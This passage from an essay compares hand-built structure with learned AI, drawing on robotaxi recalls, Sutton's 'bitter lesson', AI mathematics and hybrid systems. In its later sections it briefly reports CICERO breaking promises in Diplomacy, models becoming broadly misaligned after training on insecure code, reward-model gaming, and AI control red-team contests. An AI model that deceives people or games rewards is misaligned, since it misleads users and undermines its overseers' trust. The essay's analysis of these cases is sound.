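But because the software had separate steps, Exponent could identify which one failed, and Cruise could repair that step. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update the software that detects collisions. It estimated that without the update, an event with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. No practical amount of road testing before release would reliably have exposed a fault that rare.

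The public did not learn the truth quickly, even though the software was legible. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, found that the company had failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo: a familiar rule and a software update

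Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA.

The software had a feature to keep the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no known trouble of this kind until a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and drove the car on to clear the path.

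The feature had not changed, but a change elsewhere in the system made it apply where nobody wanted it to. In effect, the system now classed the car as obstructing a bus even when the bus had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo does not specify in its account which parts were hand-written and which were learned, so the fault can't be blamed on explicit rules alone. But the case shows that designers who can read a priority in their system may still fail to foresee when it will take effect.

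Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers identified the cause in October, and between November 5 and 17 the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles. After the correction, avoiding an obstruction no longer took precedence over waiting for a bus. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

Those citations fell within about seven weeks. Waymo's system was driving roughly two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so it received about one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of testing would have had more than a 40% chance of finding no violations. The true violation rate was probably higher, because citations miss many violations. A test that staged encounters with school buses could have found the fault much sooner, but someone would have had to think of repeating it after an update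 to the prediction software.

### Why the correction was not enough

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses even though the diagnosis was exact. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 of the cars in November 2026, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the correction was complete. The inquiry will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

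At least one later case had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

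This time the car followed its rule, but a person gave it the wrong information. A rule that depends on human advice is only as reliable as that advice, just as RSS is only as reliable as its speed measurements. Investigators could reconstruct what happened because the car, when uncertain, had sent a question that a person could read. But removing one cause of violations leaves the others in place, even when engineers fully understand the cause they removed.

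Waymo has handled some other faults by restricting where its cars may go. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more times on November 9, without any collisions. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then withdrew from freeways nationwide while it worked on a permanent fix. Earlier in the year, after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. A freeway ban is crude, but its effect is easy to predict because, as long as the ban works, no Waymo will enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with the software.

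### Tesla: red lights without a published cause

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged, including running red lights. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that 2.88 million vehicles have the software. In six reported cases, a car ran a red light and then crashed. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to address the problem there.

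The repetition at Joppa suggests that something about the place misled the software, such as the position of the lights. But neither Tesla nor NHTSA explained in the opening notice what it was or what Tesla changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the repair would help at a similar intersection without driving there. For the school buses, by contrast, Waymo named the software release, the two features that interacted and the priority it changed.

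In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla questions to assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). The answers were due on January 19, 2026. Tesla asked for more time because it had to review thousands of records by hand to find the relevant incidents, according to CBT News. In March, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for part of the answer to April 13.

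The design of the software is not the only possible reason for the contrast. Waymo owns all of its cars and can retrieve their records, while Tesla has to search through data from millions of customers' cars. Waymo had also decided to conduct a recall, which required it to describe the defect, whereas Tesla was answering questions in an open investigation. Tesla's engineers may know far more about Joppa than they have published. Tesla could also test a repair to an end-to-end network by replaying recordings of the intersection, though a good result would not explain the original mistake.

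A second investigation concerns sun glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD may have failed to detect that visibility was too poor for its cameras. Tesla updated the software, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. Estimating how the update would have performed in known failures is more informative than counting later incidents. However, this estimate is poor evidence about end-to-end driving because the fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 was released.

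Public records contain even less information about many other crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) notes that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends Tesla its data, so the company's statistics may omit some of the worst cases.

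### What the crash figures measure

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety figures. It compares its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021–2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. The table gives the IIHS rates as reported by Smart Cities Dive.

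| Source and driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Waymo, same miles | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Waymo, same miles | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 |

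The first row is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The IIHS rate, based on 64 crashes, is 68% below the human rate overall but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. The study also left out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate without improving the driving, because fewer people are there to be hurt.

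These are strong safety results for Waymo, but they can't show whether its built-in structure is responsible. Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they drive only in areas the company has chosen. Tesla relies on cameras, and its customers use FSD on almost any road with a driver ready to take over. A crash rate for supervised FSD therefore measures the software and the driver together. There is no comparable rate for Tesla's driverless cars because, according to IIHS, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. A fair test would put both designs in the same cars on the same streets, with the same supervision.

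Even that test would measure capability. Waymo reports that its cars have 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin, where the school district documented 19 cases of the cars illegally passing school buses. The passes caused no collisions, so they do not appear in the crash rates. A forecast of how the cars behave around buses would need to use the number of stopped buses they meet as its denominator.

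The school-bus fault also comes closest of these cases to a question of values, because the car had to choose between keeping out of the way and waiting. Engineers had given it both aims, the law ranks them, and a camera on the bus can record which one the car follows. Honesty is much harder to check, because there is no comparable record of whether an assistant told a user what it believes.

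## The historical record of built-in knowledge against scale

Tesla's move from hand-written code to a single network repeats an older pattern. In several fields of AI, programs with built-in expert knowledge led for years and then lost to programs that relied on more computation. Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is the best-known account of this pattern, and people often cite it as an argument against building structure into AI systems by hand.

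### Sutton's four steps

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes the pattern in four steps:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. A rival approach breaks through by scaling up search and learning.

Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. Methods that can use the extra computation keep improving, unlike methods that depend on what their designers know.

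The history of Go programs fits all four steps. Programmers spent decades encoding what strong players know, but their programs stayed far below professional level. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol using neural networks and search, having learned first from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random play, and after three days of playing against itself, it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

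Chess is a less clear example of scale beating built-in knowledge. Sutton attributes Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov to massive search, and the machine did examine about 200 million positions a second. But it evaluated them using about 8,000 features its designers had chosen, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

Sutton describes a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, where statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. But Harpy, the program that met DARPA's targets in 1976, searched a large network of hand-written grammar and pronunciations, so it relied on knowledge as well as search. Statistical methods took over more gradually after that. In vision, researchers discarded hand-made features such as edge detectors, but Sutton notes that modern networks still used convolution,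 so at least one piece of hand-built structure had survived when he wrote. He does not count the fields where built-in knowledge kept its lead, and four examples cannot show how often the pattern fails.

The most important point for values is that the goal stayed built in throughout these cases. AlphaGo Zero's designers discarded the human games but kept the rules of Go and specified what counts as a win. The program only had to learn how to pursue that goal, so its success is no evidence that a system should learn its values from data.

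### Images, molecules and proteins

In 2020, a Google team led by Alexey Dosovitskiy removed convolution too. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and learns how they relate to each other. Whether it beat a convolutional network depended on the amount of training data.

| Images used for pretraining | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million | Convolutional networks were more accurate |
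| 14 million | The two designs were about equal |
| 303 million | Vision transformer 88.6%, convolutional network 87.5% |

The percentages are scores on ImageNet, a standard test, and the transformer needed only about a quarter as much computation to reach its score. In 2023, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that convolution could match transformers at scale, although the earlier result had made convolution look like another example of the bitter lesson. They trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and the best scored 90.4%, comparable to vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. At that scale, a designer who wanted the built-in bias for some other reason could include it with little effect on accuracy.

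Chemistry has a similar argument. Wagen (2025), in *The Fundamental Wisdom of the Middle Way*, describes a cultural and philosophical divide in scientific computing between researchers who start from physics and those who start from data. One dispute is about how to handle rotation, which does not change a molecule's energy. Designers can build this symmetry into a network, so that it predicts the same energy for every rotated copy of a molecule, or they can train an ordinary network on many rotated copies and let it learn the symmetry approximately.

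The results conflict. Batzner and colleagues (2022) built rotational symmetry into a network called NequIP, which outperformed earlier models while using up to 1,000 times less training data. In *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, Wang and colleagues at Apple (2023) predicted the three-dimensional shapes of molecules better with a model that lacked the symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on simulated interactions between rigid objects and found that, with enough training on rotated copies of the data, the ordinary network needed no more data than the symmetric one. The symmetric network still did better at every amount of computation they tested.

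These comparisons measure accuracy, but the two designs also differ in predictability. A network with built-in rotational symmetry is guaranteed before training to respect that symmetry for every rotation, apart from rounding errors. An ordinary network may come very close, but someone has to test it to find out.

DeepMind gave up such a guarantee when it redesigned its protein-folding program. AlphaFold 2 (2021) assembled proteins from rigid pieces and had rotational symmetry built in. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped both features and instead places individual atoms with a diffusion model, which starts from random positions and refines them step by step. It can handle DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and it predicts how proteins bind to each other more accurately. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of built-in structure, because the designers also changed other things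 and kept some layers designed around geometry.

AlphaFold 3 also makes mistakes that AlphaFold 2's design ruled out. Many molecules have a mirror image with different effects in the body. AlphaFold 3's designers report that it produced the wrong mirror image 4.4% of the time in one test, although its input included the correct version. AlphaFold 2 could not make this mistake with an ordinary amino acid, because it built proteins from pieces that already had the right shape. AlphaFold 3 also tended to predict compact structures for the loose parts of proteins. Its designers reduced this by training it on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model, which shows those parts as long loops. AlphaFold 3 thus learned from data some of the behaviour that the older architecture had produced.

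Until 2020, the chess engine Stockfish scored positions with a hand-written formula that programmers had refined for years. Version 12 added a small neural network, trained on the engine's own scores, and used it alongside the formula. Version 16.1 (2024) removed the formula. As with H²RL, designers used hand-written knowledge to train a network and then removed that knowledge. Stockfish still uses a hand-designed search and is still one of the strongest engines in the world.

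Stockfish's programmers replaced the formula that roughly scored how good a position was, but kept the exact rules of chess. A hand-written account of honesty would be much more like that formula than like the rules. A constraint such as "the tank never overflows" is more like a rule of chess, and seems more likely to survive as systems improve.

### Are language models a case of the bitter lesson?

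People now cite language models as the bitter lesson's greatest success. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 (2019) and nearly the same architecture. It had no built-in grammar rules, but it could do many new tasks when given a few examples in its prompt.

Sutton is less sure of this reading of his essay. When Patel asked him about it in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he agreed that language models use massive computation but added that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then be another example of human knowledge that helped at first and later held a field back.

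Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton accepted that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they improved enormously by learning from the internet, but the internet is finite.

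In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) doubts that language can ever have a pure "bitter lesson" solution. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs because the rules determine who won. A language model can generate more examples of what a summary looks like, but it cannot supply the facts in them. People have to keep providing those facts, because human knowledge is a large part of what the model is supposed to learn.

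The same reasoning applies to values. Self-play cannot reveal what people want, so that information has to come from people, whether designers write it down or a network learns it from text. In Sutton's alternative, agents learn by trying things and seeing what earns reward, and he told Patel that this requires a goal from the start. A designer who followed his advice and built in no knowledge of the world would still have to write the reward, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to do that for a trait like sympathy.

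### In mathematics, the checker lasted

AI for mathematics moved from specialised hybrids to general models in less than three years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, one such hybrid, combined a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applied fixed rules to derive new facts from those given in a geometry problem. If this didn't solve the problem, the language model added a point or line, and the engine ran again. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems, while the full system solved 25.

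AlphaProof followed six months later. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and learned by reinforcement, with a proof counting as a success if it passed Lean's check.

| Date | System | What the symbolic part did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AlphaGeometry | Derived the steps of the proof | 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems |
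| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Checked or derived steps during the search | 4 of 6 problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| July 2025 | General models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Nothing | 5 of 6 problems at the next Olympiad |
| September 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | Checked the finished proof | The Navier–Stokes problem |
| November 2026 | Internal Claude model | Checked the finished proof | VP ≠ VNP |

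The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

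VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, too, the two formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers can compute the determinant quickly, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

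Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains the result. For a table with *n* rows, the number of operations is at least about

2^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *c*. "Short" here means at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*⁵. Any fixed power *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*), using logarithms to base 2. Dividing the first exponent by the second gives (*c*/*k*)(log *n*)^(1/3), which grows without limit as *n* grows. The permanent therefore eventually needs more operations than any fixed power allows. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

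Mathematicians had developed a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, whose first target was a version of this question. Neither proof uses it, which resembles Sutton's fourth step. The models still relied on human ideas, since both proofs finish with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". They had learned many such ideas, and no designer had to choose in advance which ones to build in.

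In 2022, Fortnow himself proposed a hybrid of machine learning and symbolic tools, and dreamed of a system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years. The models' success is still uneven. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow notes that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, its system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

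Lean probably lasted because it contains the rules of logic but doesn't prescribe which proof to try. Better models make it more useful. It guarantees that a proof is valid, but doesn't make the proof legible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a 17.4-million-line proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician obtained with Anthropic's models. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without a break.

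People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean, leaves this task to human readers. Mistakes are easy to make. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easier one. Lean's approval is also no evidence of the model's motives, because a correct proof passes whether the model was trying to help its users or to win their trust for some other purpose.

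### AlexNot and the case for hybrids

Researchers still build purely symbolic systems. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that Case and Danger built in 2026. It solves ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. AlexNot looks for the program that describes the examples most compactly. It varies and selects candidate programs, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns.

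AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.000035 each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the neural system that won the 2025 contest scored 24% on a private set at $0.20 a puzzle. That is more than 5,000 times AlexNot's cost per puzzle. Together, the two systems scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, so AlexNot could solve some puzzles that the neural system could not.

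General models score far higher but cost far more. By February 2026, Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) had reported 85.28% on the same public set with Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, cost about $12 a puzzle on the easier first version of the test, more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNot.

A person can read every program AlexNot finds. Two programs may fit all the examples and still give different answers for the new grid, just as "seek the coin" and "go right" both fitted CoinRun's training levels. But AlexNot keeps a range of candidate programs and estimates how likely each answer is, so an auditor can see when the examples don't determine the rule. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that adding more symbolic parts could make AI cheaper and easier to verify, though they do not want the field to return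 to purely symbolic AI.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made a broader case for hybrids, arguing that reliable AI needs explicit symbols, stored knowledge and reasoning as well as learning. In 2025 he cited the gains that language models get from running code as vindication. The high scores on ARC give him some support. Symbolica's agent works through code, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a similar system from the company Poetiq. Poetiq's system has a general model write a program for each puzzle, then runs the program, checks the result and fixes any errors.

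Defenders of scale reply that engineers can always improve the best current network by attaching hand-made parts. Both sides therefore expect a hybrid to be in the lead, and the real test is whether a larger, simpler system later overtakes it, as general models overtook AlphaProof. Hybrids with specialised knowledge have mostly been overtaken. Code interpreters and proof checkers have done better, perhaps because they are not tied to particular puzzles or theorems.

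Meta's CICERO (2022), a hybrid from this debate, also tested something close to a value. It played Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal, at the level of strong human players. A planner chose its intended moves, and a language model wrote messages to match them. The designers meant this to keep CICERO honest, since it would announce only what it planned to do. But the planner could choose differently on the next turn, and Park and colleagues (2023) documented games in which CICERO made promises and then broke them. The designers had built in agreement between messages and current plans, which is only one part of honesty.

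### Would anyone use a safer but weaker design?

Apart from a few cases like these, the historical record is about capability, and a very capable system can still be hard to predict. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. In 2024, some of the same researchers tried several defences, including replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Newly trained opponents still beat every version.

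Capability still matters indirectly, because developers may not use a safer design that performs much worse. Suppose the computing power a developer can afford doubles every year. A design that needs twice as much computation for the same results is then a year behind its rivals. One that needs 100 times as much is nearly seven years behind, and one that needs 1,000 times as much is about ten. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need between 100 and 1,000 times as much. If that multiple also grew with the size of the system, the design would fall further behind every year.

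The strength of this argument depends on how the system is used. A company that sells a general assistant could lose its customers within months if its model is less capable, but the operator of a power grid may prefer an older controller that comes with a proof. Regulators can also impose a loss of capability, as California did when it banned Waymo from its freeways. Some structure reduces capability little or not at all. Convolution did not hold back the largest image networks, and the shielded agents that Alshiekh and colleagues tested usually learned faster than unshielded ones. The argument is strongest for the most capable general systems, whose values also matter most.

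Larger models probably make fewer errors of competence, but they can also be more prone to misalignment. When Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, the more capable ones became more broadly misaligned, and the weakest hardly changed. This result counts against the view of some defenders of scale that learned values will become more predictable as models grow. They expect larger models to rely less on crude shortcuts and to have internal parts that are easier to interpret, so that hand-made safety features designed for small systems become obsolete.

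### Safety methods that improve with computation

*The Sweet Lesson*, an essay on an AI safety forum, draws a different conclusion from Sutton's argument. If methods that make use of more computation tend to win, safety methods should be of that kind too. Its examples include:

- **Debate:** two AI assistants argue with each other, and a longer, deeper debate should give more confidence that they are being honest.
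- **Control:** one team tries to get harmful actions past another team's safeguards, and longer contests give better estimates of the risk.
- **Scientist AI:** more computation brings the predictor's estimates of harm closer to the correct probabilities.
- **Interpretability:** tools explain the most important parts of a model's behaviour first and cover more of it as their computing budget grows.

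Unlike a fixed list of concepts, methods like these could keep pace with the systems they are meant to make safe. The essay adds the condition that the result the method approaches with unlimited computation must itself be safe. Theorists would study that ideal result, and experiments would test whether real systems come close enough to it.

A commenter gave an example of partial success. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. After a while, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. Larger reward models reduce the gap between score and quality. Another commenter asked how the proposal differs from "scalable oversight", the existing effort to extend human supervision to systems more capable than people. The reply was that such methods often improve with computation, but their designers have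 not explicitly required this.

Computation cannot supply information that is missing from the data. Suppose an ideal predictor studies CoinRun's original training levels and starts by assigning a 50% probability to each of two goals the designers might have intended, "seek the coin" and "go right". Both goals explain every reward equally well, so the probabilities stay at 50% however long the predictor runs. The predictor is still better than an agent that runs confidently to the wall, because its users could see that it was uncertain and ask which goal was intended.

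The adversary in minimax regret training can make better use of extra computation by searching for levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour. The agent then needs correct rewards in those levels. A line of code can provide them in CoinRun, but training for honesty would require people to judge which answers were honest, and cheaper computation does not by itself improve their judgement.
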